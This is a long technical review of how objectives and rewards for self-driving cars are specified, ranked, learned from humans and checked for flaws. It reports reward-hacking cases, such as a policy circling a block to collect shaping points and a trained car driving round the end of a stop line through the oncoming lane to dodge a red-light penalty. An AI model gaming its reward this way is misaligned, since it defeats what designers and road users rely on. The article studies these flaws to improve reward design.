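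That holds when the outcome of each trajectory is known, but not for the average score that reinforcement learning would try to reduce. If a policy crashes once in 1,000 trips, the crashes add only 0.032 points to its average score, whereas drifting one band further out of its lane on every trip adds a full point. Training on this score would therefore favor better lane-keeping even when it leads to more crashes. Halder and colleagues avoid this problem because their planner predicts a single future in which every other road user keeps a constant velocity, but it doesn't account for what happens if one of them changes speed or direction.

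A test on 1,750 traffic scenes with 12 ranked rules compared the single-number method with the usual stepwise method, which finds the best possible result for the top rule, makes that result a constraint, and then moves on to the next rule. The stepwise method found no acceptable trajectory in 51.3% of the scenes, probably because the planner generates trajectories at random and few of them meet every constraint exactly. Acceptable trajectories did exist in those scenes, since the trajectory found at one stage always meets the constraints for the next. In the other scenes the two methods found almost equally good solutions, but the single-number method took 0.38 seconds on average and the stepwise method took 4.9.

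The 12 rules are ranked differently from those in the three-rule example, with staying in lane sixth and keeping to the schedule last. If followed literally, this order would keep the van behind the lorry, whereas the order in the example would have it go round. A ranking, like a set of weights, may work in one scene and be wrong in another.

### Rulebooks

A complete ranking also forces designers to settle questions they may have no good answer to, such as whether keeping clear of an obstacle matters more than staying in lane. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) proposed a way to leave such questions open. They worked at the self-driving car company nuTonomy and wrote that its cars used the approach.

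Each rule in a rulebook is a function that gives a trajectory a violation score of 0 or more. Two rules can be ranked one above the other, be equal in rank, or have no ranking between them. Trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if this condition holds:

for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less

Suppose the van's rulebook puts risk at the top, treats risks below 2 in a million as no violation, and leaves delay and line-crossing unranked against each other. Crossing fast ranks below both other options because it violates the top rule. Waiting causes more delay than crossing slowly but avoids crossing the line, and no higher rule separates the two, so either is acceptable under the rulebook. If the designers rank delay above line-crossing, the van crosses slowly, and if they rank line-crossing higher, it waits.

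They could also rank delay and crossing the line equally and combine them into one rule with a weighted sum. At the earlier prices, waiting costs 120 cents and crossing slowly costs 50, so the van crosses. The weights are still arbitrary, but they affect only the choice between delay and crossing the line, and the van can't accept a risk above the threshold to save time.

Censi and colleagues give a similar example with an obstacle and four trajectories. One stops behind the obstacle, one squeezes past within the lane, and two leave the lane to give the obstacle more room. Avoiding a blockage comes first and path length comes last. Lane-keeping and clearance come in between, and neither ranks above the other. Stopping is the worst choice, and the shorter of the two wide paths beats the longer one, but the rulebook doesn't rank squeezing past against the shorter wide path.

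With a rulebook, the car can compare violations even when every outcome is bad. If one rule measures the energy of an impact on a human body, the car has a reason to brake even when it can't avoid hitting someone. However, ranking the rules badly can lead to a bad choice. In another example, the rule against collisions that are the car's fault ranks above the rule against collisions that others cause. The car therefore hits an object in its own lane instead of swerving into an oncoming vehicle, which is sensible. But a strict ranking by fault would also make the car accept a serious crash caused by someone else to avoid causing a minor one itself.

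Censi and colleagues prove that three kinds of change preserve every clear preference in the original rulebook: ranking two rules that were unranked, merging rules of equal rank, and adding a new rule at the very bottom. A regulator could therefore issue a basic rulebook and let each region or manufacturer fill in the gaps, and it would be clear who decided what. The proof doesn't cover a new rule added higher up, where a law on passing cyclists would presumably belong. Because the car has to choose an action, nuTonomy's developers kept settling the open rankings until they had a complete order.

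### Rulebooks when the outcome is uncertain

The original rulebooks compare outcomes that have already happened, but a planner has to choose before it knows what others will do. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, extends the method by giving each rule a measure of risk and a threshold:

violation = the larger of (risk − threshold) and 0

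The risk can be the average violation, the worst possible one, or the average over the worst few per cent of cases. In the paper's example, a car drives at 54 km/h and pedestrians walk on the pavement 25 m ahead. The violation in a collision is the square of the speed in metres per second.

| Manoeuvre | Chance that someone steps out | Average violation | Worst violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | 0.225 | 225 |
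| Slow down gently | 1% | 1.75 | 175 |
| Brake hard to a stop | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Move 1 m sideways | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |

Slowing gently makes a collision less severe but ten times as likely, because some pedestrians take it as a sign that the car is letting them cross. Slowing gently is therefore worse on average than not slowing, but better in the worst case.

The rulebook ranks collisions first and lane-keeping second. Traffic flow and comfort come below both and are not ranked against each other. If the designers accept a collision risk of 1 in 1,000, the car keeps going, because that breaks no other rule. If they accept only a lower risk, the car moves sideways if they tolerate a metre out of lane and brakes hard if they don't. If they look only at the worst case and set the threshold at 200, it slows gently. These probabilities are illustrative. A real threshold would have to be far stricter,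 because a car that passed ten such groups a day at a risk of 1 in 1,000 would hit someone about every 100 days.

Wongpiromsarn proves that the method never produces circular preferences and that any trajectory within all the thresholds counts as optimal. If the thresholds are generous, the objective therefore doesn't favor driving more safely than they require. Existing planning algorithms for rulebooks work only with average risk and with violations that add up along the trip, so designers who care most about rare disasters would need new algorithms.

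### ScenicRules

Even writing down an order is difficult when there are many rules. Chang and colleagues calculate that the 19 rules in their ScenicRules benchmark can be ordered in more than 10³⁵ ways. They sort the rules into seven groups and rank the groups. Rules that directly affect safety come first, then rules about keeping to the proper parts of the road, and rules about progress and comfort come last. This order would also keep the van behind the lorry, but users can change it for a particular setting, for example by moving progress above the rules about the road for an ambulance on duty.

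The benchmark has 200 common scenes and 27 near-accidents reconstructed from Californian collision reports. The researchers ran two systems in simulation, a planner with hand-written rules and a policy trained by reinforcement learning. A search program varied details such as speeds to find failures. The systems broke at least one rule in 77% to 99% of runs, depending on the set of scenes. Because the search targeted failures, these percentages don't measure how often the systems would fail in ordinary traffic.

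The researchers also gave each run an error value, in which breaking a rule counts for more the more rules rank below it. The hand-written planner had a lower average error than the other system in common scenes but a higher one in near-accidents. In near-accidents without pedestrians or cyclists, its average error was 0.47, compared with 0.25 for the other system. A benchmark with only common scenes would therefore have ranked the hand-written planner first. The error value reflects which rules a system broke but not how badly, so a light bump counts the same as a fatal crash.

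The researchers checked the order itself by comparing it with people's choices between pairs of trajectories in 92 scenes. The rulebook's ranking matched the majority's choice on 80.9% of pairs. The median individual agreed with the majority on about 84%, so there was little room for improvement. In one scene with pedestrians close to the car, the rulebook ranked changing lanes higher, while most people wanted the car to hold its course. The researchers had to leave out progress and comfort because of limitations in the data, so the comparison can't show whether people would want the van to wait behind the lorry or go round it.

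## Learning the objective from human drivers and judges

Every method in the previous section needs numbers from the designers, such as a penalty for crossing the line or a risk threshold. Designers can also try to infer these numbers from what people do or prefer.

| Method | Data | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | recorded human driving | a policy, with no objective for driving |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | recorded human driving | an objective under which that driving scores well |
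| Learning from pairwise judgements | people's choices between two trajectories | an objective that scores the preferred trajectories higher |
| Inverse reward design | a reward that designers wrote, and the situations they wrote it for | a range of objectives they may have meant, with a probability for each |

Apart from imitation learning, these methods traditionally assume that the objective is a weighted sum and learn only the weights. Knox and colleagues point out that someone still has to choose the attributes. If nobody lists clearance from cyclists, the method cannot learn a weight for it, however much data it has. A neural network that scores whole trajectories could avoid this problem, but how it trades time against harm is harder to work out.

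### Learning from recorded driving

Imitation learning copies what drivers did without learning their reasons. According to *DynVLA* (2026), it tends to produce trajectories that look human but are unsafe, and to average several good plans into a poor one. For example, if half the recorded drivers pass a fallen branch on the left and half on the right, the average of their paths runs into the branch.

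Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the objective behind the driving. A common version assumes that drivers choose a trajectory more often the better it scores:

P(τ) is proportional to exp(G(τ))

The program then looks for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. Suppose speeding saves one minute on one road and three minutes on another. Half the drivers speed on the first road and 80% on the second. If a minute costs them w points and a breach costs b, then:

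w × 1 − b = ln(50/50) = 0

w × 3 − b = ln(80/20) ≈ 1.39

Both w and b come out at about 0.69, so these drivers treat a breach as no worse than a minute's delay. The van's designers had treated a breach as equal to six minutes' delay. A van trained on the learned weights would speed whenever that saved more than a minute, because the method assumes that drivers' actions reflect their preferences. It can't distinguish a driver who thinks the limit is too low from one who missed the sign.

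The weight on crashes is harder to learn, because recorded driving contains almost no crashes. Suppose the delivery firm records 1,000 hours of driving at an average of 30 km/h, or 30,000 km. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of about 829,000 km between police-reported crashes for American drivers. At that rate, about one such collection in 28 would include a crash.

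The recordings do show drivers taking care, for instance by slowing down past a parked lorry. But this reveals only the weight they put on harm multiplied by the risk they perceived, and the recordings don't show that risk. If a driver gives up three seconds, or 0.05 points on the van's scale, to remove a 1 in 10 million chance of a death, the driver's weight on a death must be at least 500,000 points. If the chance was 1 in a million, the minimum is only 50,000. Both figures are far below the 26 million points calculated from official prices.

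### Learning from pairwise judgements

People find it hard to give trips consistent scores, but they can often say which of two is better. The usual model turns these choices into scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(G(B) − G(A)))

If the two trajectories score the same, the model predicts that judges will split evenly between them. If 80% of judges prefer A, then 1 + exp(G(B) − G(A)) = 1/0.8 = 1.25, so exp(G(B) − G(A)) = 0.25 and A's score is ln 4, or about 1.39, higher than B's.

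| Share of judges who prefer A | G(A) − G(B) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 80% | 1.39 |
| 95% | 2.94 |
| 99% | 4.60 |

The gaps between scores add up, so if 80% prefer A to B and 80% prefer B to C, the model predicts that 94% will prefer A to C. If only 70% do, no set of scores fits all three results.

The model measures how much judges agree, which may differ from how much the outcome matters. Perhaps 99% of judges would prefer a normal trip to one that ends with a scraped bumper, and 99% would prefer it to one that ends with a death. Both percentages give a gap of 4.60, so the learned objective would treat the scrape and the death as equally bad. To separate them, researchers would have to ask about risks, such as whether a 20-minute trip with a 1 in a million chance of a death is better than a 24-minute trip with a 1 in 10 million chance, but few people have any intuition for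 such numbers. An 80% majority can also consist of two groups who disagree completely, such as drivers and cyclists.

Judges who watch short clips may not see the risk. Suppose the van passes a parked lorry at 40 km/h in one clip and at 15 km/h in another, and the faster pass hits a child once in 10,000 times. In almost every clip nothing happens, and the faster pass looks more competent. If 80% of judges choose it, the learned objective scores the dangerous manoeuvre 1.39 points higher. The researchers could tell the judges how likely a crash is, but someone would have to estimate that probability first.

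Researchers have started to train models on such data to judge driving. *DriveCritic* (2025) trains a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to pick the more reasonable of two trajectories. For 1,100 pairs, the researchers gave GPT-5 the answer people had chosen and had it write the reasoning, which the smaller model then learned to reproduce. That reasoning may differ from the people's own. In some ambiguous scenes, people's preferences sometimes favoured cautious progress and sometimes penalised it.

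*DriveJudge* (2026) tested a later judge on 862 pairs from the same collection, after removing pairs without a clear preference. GPT-4 had labelled the pairs and people had verified the labels. Removing the unclear pairs makes the test cleaner, but it discards the close calls, which reveal the most about how people trade one attribute against another. In the speeding example, the road where drivers split evenly showed how much weight drivers gave to a breach.

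Other projects use ratings to tune the driving network itself. *VL-DPO* (2026) first trains a planner to imitate the human trajectory with the highest rating in each scene. A vision-language model then ranks pairs of trajectories, and further training makes the preferred one in each pair more likely, without learning a separate objective. The researchers describe the result as more efficient and human-like than the cautious baseline. However, a different version, which used the vision-language model's suggested manoeuvre as an input, matched the reference paths most closely, with an average displacement error of 2.715. That error doesn't measure legality or the chance of a crash.

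*Learning Personalized Driving Styles via Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tunes a planner towards the driving style people prefer. *DriveDPO* (2025) criticises that approach for not explicitly considering safety. A passenger may like a brisk style that endangers cyclists, so matching the passenger's taste more closely is not evidence of safer driving.

Researchers can test a learned objective on judgements they kept back from training, but this only shows how well it predicts the judges. If the judges overlook a child behind a lorry, an objective that predicts their judgements perfectly will also omit the risk to that child. Knox and colleagues see no apparent way to evaluate a learned reward without already knowing the true objective, which nobody knows for driving. They consider it unacceptable to trust such a reward blindly in a car.

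### Treating the written reward as evidence

Designers who write a reward by hand usually have certain situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) treats the written reward as evidence about what they intended, and assumes that it works well in the situations they trained on:

P(written reward | intended objective) is proportional to exp(β × V)

Here V is the average score, under the intended objective, of the driving that the written reward produces in training. The number β reflects how well designers choose rewards. The method then uses the written reward to infer the probability of each objective the designers might have intended.

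Suppose the van's designers could have written a reward with or without a term for clearance from cyclists. The van gives cyclists room if the reward includes the term and passes close otherwise. The table shows an illustrative value for each behaviour on a street with cyclists.

| Behaviour | If the designers care about clearance | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Pass close | 10 | 14 |
| Give room | 13 | 13 |

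The designers leave the term out, and β is 1. If the training streets had cyclists, designers who cared about clearance would have left it out 5% of the time, since 1/(1 + e³) ≈ 0.05, and designers who didn't care would have left it out 73% of the time. A prior probability of 50% that the designers care therefore drops to 6%.

If the training streets had no cyclists, both rewards would have produced the same driving, so the omission isn't evidence for either one and the probability stays at 50%. When the van meets its first cyclist, passing close has an expected value of 12 and giving room has a value of 13, so it gives room. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) describes the purpose of the method as avoiding problems in new situations that the written reward handles badly.

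The method depends on the designers noticing bad driving in training. If there were cyclists on the training streets and nobody noticed the close passes, the program treats that oversight as a deliberate choice. At 6%, passing close has an expected value of about 13.8, so the van does it.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) makes the designers' job easier by letting them write a separate reward for each training situation, such as one for the street past the school and another for the main road. The program combines the rewards into one estimate of the intended objective, assuming that the designers wrote each reward independently of the others.

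### Adding reinforcement learning after imitation

Like *CARE-Drive*, *DynVLA* uses the NAVSIM score as the reward in its reinforcement learning stage, plus a point for correctly formatted output. A higher score may mean fewer simulated collisions, but the score has no term for obeying traffic lights.

Some "preference" training uses an automatic evaluator instead of human judges to rank examples. In *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026), the planner proposes trajectories, which are scored automatically and sorted into better and worse examples. The method considers only the quarter of the candidates closest to the human driver's path. This keeps the driving natural, but a safer manoeuvre very different from the human's could never become a preferred example.

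*Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (2026) warns that an imitation policy fine-tuned with reinforcement learning may drift until it performs worse than the original, even when the reward includes an imitation term. The paper's system uses imitation and reinforcement learning in parallel instead of one after the other.

### Rewards written by language models

A language model can write the reward function and revise it based on how the car drives. In *LearningFlow* (2025), one program analyses the driving task and another writes the reward as code that returns both the total and each part. After a round of training, a third program uses the success rate and each part of the reward to revise the code for the next round.

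*AED* (2025) uses language models to search for weaknesses in driving policies. It describes two related methods: Eureka, in which a language model reflects on its earlier rewards, and In-Context Preference Learning, which replaces a hand-written measure of success with people's preferences.

This automates a habit researchers already had. Eight research groups told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted them by trial and error. A reward tuned this way may suit only the tests used to tune it. A language model might well include cyclists when an engineer forgets them, but the loop keeps whatever raises the success rate. Suppose success means arriving without a crash. If a penalty of 2 for running a red light gives 90% success and a penalty of 0.2 gives 93%, the loop will keep the smaller penalty. The car would then crash less or arrive more often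 in simulation, but it might obey the law less.

### Gigaflow and varied weights

Gigaflow, a system that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues built at Apple, uses no human driving data. It learns by self-play, in which copies of the same network control every moving road user in a simulator, from pedestrians to lorries. The researchers ran 38,400 simulated worlds at once, with up to 150 road users in each. The network drove 1.6 billion km in a full training run, which took less than ten days on a single machine with eight processors.

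The researchers wrote the reward by hand but gave every road user random weights at the start of each episode. The weight on collisions varies from 0 to 3 and the weight on running a red light from 0 to 1, so some drivers are cautious and others have little or no reason to avoid crashing. Each copy of the driving policy receives its own weights but not those of the others, so it has to drive without knowing what its neighbours intend to do.

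Developers can choose the weights after training, without retraining the network. For a long safety test, the researchers set the collision weight to 3 and the red-light weight to 1. The penalty for a collision is its weight plus 0.1 for each metre per second of speed, so a crash at 50 km/h adds 4.4 points, compared with 1 for running a red light. The penalty is the same whether the car hits a lorry or a pedestrian. The researchers suggest that developers could also adjust the weights until the car drives like an ideal recorded driver. That would be another way to learn an objective from human driving, but the recordings would still contain too few crashes to determine the collision weight.

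Gigaflow's reward has no penalty for speeding because the simulator caps each vehicle's speed. Red lights last at most 10 seconds in training because the network could earn more reward by running longer ones. Gigaflow discounts later rewards by 0.1% for every 0.3 seconds, so a 10-second wait reduces a goal's value by about 3% and a one-minute wait reduces it by about 18%. If reaching a goal is worth 1 point and running a red light loses 0.1, a driver maximizing reward would wait at a 10-second light but run a one-minute light. The researchers found that the trained network nevertheless waits at much longer lights in benchmarks.

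On the nuPlan benchmark, Gigaflow scored 93.8, against 92.2 for the best earlier system. nuPlan doesn't penalise running red lights, so the score doesn't show whether Gigaflow stops at them. On scenes from Waymo's recordings, with simulated drivers in the other cars, Gigaflow collided in 0.43% of cases, compared with 4.59% for a policy trained by imitation. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed all 187 collisions and judged that their car could have avoided five of them.

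In the long test, Gigaflow averaged more than 3 million km between incidents, several times the distance between police-reported crashes for American drivers. But cautious copies of the same network drove every other vehicle, which made the traffic much easier to handle than real traffic. *Pictura* (2026) adds that the network relies on exact information about its surroundings that few if any on-board sensors could supply. The researchers themselves say that real-world tests are needed before making claims about real roads.

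### An attempt to repeat it

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) followed much of Gigaflow's design on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to use the car. Their networks had about a tenth as many adjustable numbers as Gigaflow's and far less training. The table compares their better network with Gigaflow and a hand-written expert planner on Longest6, a set of long routes in the CARLA simulator. All figures except the driving score are infraction rates.

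| System | Driving score | Hit a vehicle | Ran a red light | Ignored a stop sign | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written expert | 83 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Gigaflow | 92 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Sisask and colleagues | 23 | 0.10 | 2.82 | 0.64 | 0.86 |

Gigaflow hit fewer vehicles than the expert and obeyed lights and stop signs about as well, although it left the road more often. Its higher score therefore reflects fewer collisions rather than better obedience to the law. The Tartu network hit vehicles almost as rarely as Gigaflow but was far worse at obeying the law.

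Sisask and colleagues examined 110 of the red-light violations. About 84% arose because CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the stop line but not yet fully entered the junction when the light turns red. In the other 16%, the car exploited a gap in the training program, which recorded a violation only if the car crossed the stop line. The line covered only the lane leading into the junction, so the car drove round the end of it through the oncoming lane.

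The reward had no penalty for passing a stop sign, because the map didn't distinguish stop signs from the much more common give-way signs. The researchers therefore built 63 scenes in which a car on a main road and a car from a side road would collide if neither slowed down. The cars never collided, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way, even though it had priority. Hiding the line from the network changed the outcome in only one scene, so the cars had evidently learned to avoid each other without learning which one had priority.

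They had no reward for giving way to pedestrians either, and they stopped for someone waiting at a crossing in 39% of 64 scenes. When the pedestrian was already crossing, the car drove in front of them 15% of the time and usually passed behind them instead of stopping. A human driver who did this would alarm the pedestrian, but a reward that counts only collisions does not penalize it.

Varying the weights did produce drivers that behaved differently. Pairs of vehicles that both had a collision weight below 0.1 were 1% of all pairs but accounted for 8% of the collisions. However, raising the weight for leaving the road above 0.25 made no further difference. Doubling a penalty may therefore not change a car's behaviour if the car already avoids what the penalty is for.

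### Half an hour of human driving

Self-play can produce driving habits that work among copies of the same network but confuse everyone else. *SPACeR* (2025) addresses this by rewarding the car for behaving like a large model of human driving. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) asked how little human data would be enough.

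Their reward gives 1 point for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road, with no other terms. They first trained a small network to imitate 30 minutes of recorded driving. They then trained a new policy by self-play and penalised it for straying from what the first network would do in the same situation. They tested the policy in 10,000 new scenes in which the other road users repeated their recorded movements.

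| Training | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Reached the goal safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, 52 days of driving | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |
| Self-play alone | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play with 30 minutes of driving | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |

The human data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds but more than doubled the rate of leaving the road, so the overall success rate hardly changed. In a closely related comparison, collisions were also milder with the human data. Only 2% changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph (24 km/h), compared with 23% without it.

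Human data also slowed the car. The policy trained by self-play alone drove very fast, because discounting makes earlier arrival worth more. With the imitator's influence, the average run took 64 steps instead of 38, and the cars kept longer gaps and gave way more often. A car may learn to speed from recordings of drivers who speed, but those recordings can still be a better guide than a formula with no penalty for haste.

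This improves simulated safety, not just a composite score. It's less clear how much of the improvement would carry over to real streets, since the recorded road users couldn't react to the car. In the 200 hardest scenes, at-fault collisions rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%. Cornelisse and colleagues measured collisions, progress and resemblance to human driving in these comparisons, but not compliance with traffic law. The reward doesn't include traffic law either, so the policy could only have learned rules such as giving way from the half hour of recordings or from the need to avoid collisions.

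## Checking an objective before training on it

Training a driving network can take a week or more, and a fault in the objective may not show until the car drives badly. Designers can find many faults sooner by calculating the objective's value for a few simple trips. Knox and colleagues described eight such checks in 2021 and published a journal version in 2023.

| Check | What designers do | A failure in the van's objective |
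|---|---|---|
| Shaping | look for terms that reward a way of driving instead of an outcome | points for staying in the middle of the lane |
| Preference order | take two trips that everyone would rank the same way and compare their scores | a crash halfway outscores staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | find the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score equally | one crash every 100 km |
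| Loopholes | watch a trained policy for odd habits and ask whether the formula rewards them | circling a block to collect points |
| Missing attributes | list the outcomes that have no term | no term for wear |
| Redundant attributes | look for two terms that measure the same outcome | collisions and repair bills |
| Trial and error | ask whether anyone changed the formula to make training go better | a crash penalty lowered until the van moved |
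| Incomplete description | write down the reward, the discount factor, the length of a step and what ends a trip | no rule on whether a crash ends the trip |

An objective that fails any of the first four checks has a flaw, while failing any of the last four means designers should look more closely. Only the loophole check needs a trained car. The first section covered missing and redundant attributes.

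### Shaping and the van that circles the block

Designers can find shaping by asking, for each term in the formula, whether anyone would care about it if the trip ended the same way. The shop cares about a minute's delay, but nobody cares how far the van was from the middle of its lane, so a term for lane position is shaping. Designers can use shaping if they have either a method with a proven guarantee or a good argument that it does no harm.

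Suppose the van learns slowly because the 50 points for delivery only come at the end. The designers add 1 point for every 100 m that the van gets closer to the shop, and deduct nothing when it moves away. The van can then drive round a square block with sides of 100 m. One side brings it 100 m closer and earns a point, the opposite side takes it 100 m further away with no deduction, and the other two make no difference. At 30 km/h a lap takes 48 seconds, which loses 0.8 points for time. Each lap therefore gains 0.2 points, so the van can always raise its score by driving another lap before it delivers. Knox and colleagues cite several published cases of learners that travelled in circles to collect the same reward repeatedly.

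Deducting a point for every 100 m driven in the wrong direction removes the net gain from this loop. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for Sophy, a system that races cars in a video game. Sophy gains reward for overtaking an opponent and loses reward when overtaken. If the two amounts are equal, it gains no net reward by letting an opponent pass and then overtaking again.

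Potential-based shaping extends this idea to any kind of hint. Designers choose a function Φ, the potential, that gives each situation a number, such as minus the distance left to the shop. When the van goes from situation s to situation s′, it receives an extra reward of:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor. The standard proof is in a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, and the main step is short. Over a trip of T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to:

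(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) + … = γᵀΦ_T − Φ₀

The potential of every situation between the start and the end appears twice with opposite signs, so it cancels. If the designers set the potential to zero wherever a trip can end, only −Φ₀ remains, which is the same for every trip from the depot, whatever the van does on the way. The shaping therefore adds the same amount to every policy's expected return, so the best policies stay the best. It can still speed up learning, because the van gets feedback at each step instead of waiting for the delivery.

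Setting the potential to zero at the end of every trip is easy to forget. The table shows the extra points for four trips, with no discounting and with Φ equal to minus the distance left in units of 100 m.

| Trip | Points for getting closer only | Change in potential | Change in potential, with zero at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Delivered after 50 laps of the block | 150 | 100 | 100 |
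| Crashed halfway | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Parked until time runs out | 0 | 0 | 100 |

In the third column, a van gains nothing by circling, but one that crashes halfway still gets 50 points more than a parked one. In the last column, the shaping no longer favours any trip over another, so their ranking depends only on the rest of the objective.

A reward can look potential-based without having the guarantee. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) scores progress by taking the distance to the goal before a step, subtracting κ times the distance after it, then dividing by speed and cutting off extreme values. Potential-based shaping would use the same subtraction, with the discount factor γ in place of κ. But κ is greater than 1, while a discount factor is at most 1, and with the division and cutoff as well, the terms no longer cancel. The reward may still lead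 to good driving, but the 1999 proof doesn't cover it.

### Comparing trips in pairs

For the second check, designers need only two trips and general agreement about which is worse. Knox and colleagues compare a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that never leaves its parking space. Nearly everyone would prefer the car that stays parked.

An objective that rewards progress along the way can score a crash above parking. At 1 point per kilometre, the van has earned 5 points by the time it crashes, so crashing scores better than parking if the crash penalty is below 5. An objective that rewards only delivery avoids this problem. The crashed van then earns nothing and loses 10 points for its 10 minutes on the road, so it scores below the 0 for parking even without a crash penalty.

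Comparing other pairs reveals other mistakes. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* lists a bonus that some researchers give for every time step without a collision. If the van received 0.1 points a second, it would earn 360 points for an hour at the depot. A 20-minute delivery would earn only 150, with 120 from the bonus and 30 from the rest of the objective, so the van would score higher by staying at the depot.

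### How many crashes an objective accepts

An objective can rank the crashed van below the parked one and still tolerate far too many crashes. The third check measures this. Parking has a certain result, whereas setting out is a gamble between a completed trip and a crash. The designers look for the probability of success, p, at which the gamble and the certain result score the same:

G(parked) = p × G(completed) + (1 − p) × G(crashed)

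Suppose the van earns 1 point per kilometre, loses C points for a crash, and crashes halfway when it does crash. For a trip of L kilometres:

0 = p × L + (1 − p) × (L/2 − C)

Rearranging gives the number of completed trips for each crashed one:

p/(1 − p) = C/L − 1/2

Each crashed trip adds another half-length of driving, so the distance per crash is:

(C/L − 1/2 + 1/2) × L = C

The indifference point is therefore one crash per C kilometres, whatever the length of the trip. With a penalty of 100 and a 10 km trip, the van completes 9.5 trips for each crash. It earns 95 points on those trips and 5 on the way to the crash, and then loses 100.

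With a penalty of 100 points for a crash and a reward of 10 points for a trip, any policy that crashes less than once in 100 km outscores staying parked. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) cites about 800,000 km per police-reported crash for American drivers and as little as 24,800 km per crash in San Francisco, though the two figures may not cover the same kinds of crash. For a policy with a crash rate in that range to score the same as staying parked, the penalty would have to be between 24,800 and 800,000 points.

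The objective in the first section is only slightly better. It gives a brisk delivery 29 points and a trip that ends in a crash −1,000. Driving and parking therefore have the same average score when the car crashes about once every 34.5 deliveries, or once every 350 km. For them to be equal at one crash every 800,000 km, a crashed trip would have to score about −2.3 million.

The indifference point is only the worst driving that still beats parking, and training keeps improving the policy beyond it as long as the extra safety doesn't lose too many points elsewhere. An indifference point below the human average also doesn't prove that the penalty is too small, because many trips are worth making at a higher risk than usual, which is why people drive in heavy rain. For example, a death counted as 26 million points at official prices, so if one crash in 130 were fatal, deaths alone would justify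 a penalty of 200,000 points per crash. With 29 points per delivery, driving would then tie with parking at one crash per 69,000 km.

A small penalty also affects the choice between two policies that both drive. With C = 100, a policy that crashes once in 1,000 km loses 0.1 points per kilometre, and one that crashes once in 10,000 km loses 0.01. The safer policy scores higher only if it covers at least 91% as much distance in the same time. Few people would accept ten times as many crashes per kilometre to travel about 10% further.

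### What the survey found

Knox and colleagues applied their checks to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, most of them from leading conferences and journals. They studied ten closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, step length and conditions for ending a trip, so Knox and colleagues had to ask the other papers' researchers for the missing details.

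Thirteen of the 19 rewards clearly included shaping, and two more arguably did. Designers deducted points for changing lanes, for steering away from straight ahead and, in one case, for having the turn signal on. None of the eight shaped rewards in the closely studied papers kept the shaping separate from the true reward. One team reported that its racing cars failed to take the best line round the track, partly because the shaping kept them near the middle.

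Nine of the ten rewards had enough information for the next two checks. In the tenth, crashes seemed to be impossible. Seven of the nine scored crashing halfway higher than staying parked. The table shows two of those seven and the two that passed. The returns depend on assumptions about speed and distance that Knox and colleagues list.

| Reward | Crashed halfway | Parked | Completed | Distance per crash at the tie |
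|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA simulator (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | no tie |
| Toromanoff and colleagues (2020) | 599 | 25 | 1,200 | no tie |
| Junctions with a blocked view (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.11 km |
| LeTS-Drive, for crowded streets (2019) | −2,342 | −120 | −31 | 1.02 km |

The reward published with CARLA gave 1 point per metre and deducted 0.00002 points for total collision damage, so wrecking the car lowered the score as much as losing 0.02 mm of progress. LeTS-Drive had the strictest reward of the nine, with a penalty that grew with the square of the speed. (The article's appendix prints −515.71 for the crashed trip, but only −2,342 fits the formula and the final result.) LeTS-Drive's indifference point is low partly because the assumed crash happened at walking pace. At 50 km/h, with everything else the same, it would be about 87 km per crash.

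For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how often a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 would crash. They multiplied the risk of a sober driver of that age by 37. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than the drunk teenager's. Even under the LeTS-Drive reward, a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as the teenager and still score as well as a parked car. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair to one of the nine rewards, which was for a racing game.

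In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving (Abstract Reprint)*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2024) summed up the survey results as "near-universal flaws". The survey covered a few research projects, all several years old, and did not include companies' private objectives.

### Newer rewards

Several rewards from 2025 and 2026 include enough numbers to run the same test. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025), for example, gives 25 points for arriving and deducts 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. The table leaves out that reward's terms for speed, progress and comfort, and assumes a parked car scores 0 under every reward.

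| Reward | Points for driving | Points for a crash | Crash rate at which driving and parking tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaeger and colleagues | 100 per route | −1 | no tie: a crash halfway scores 49 |
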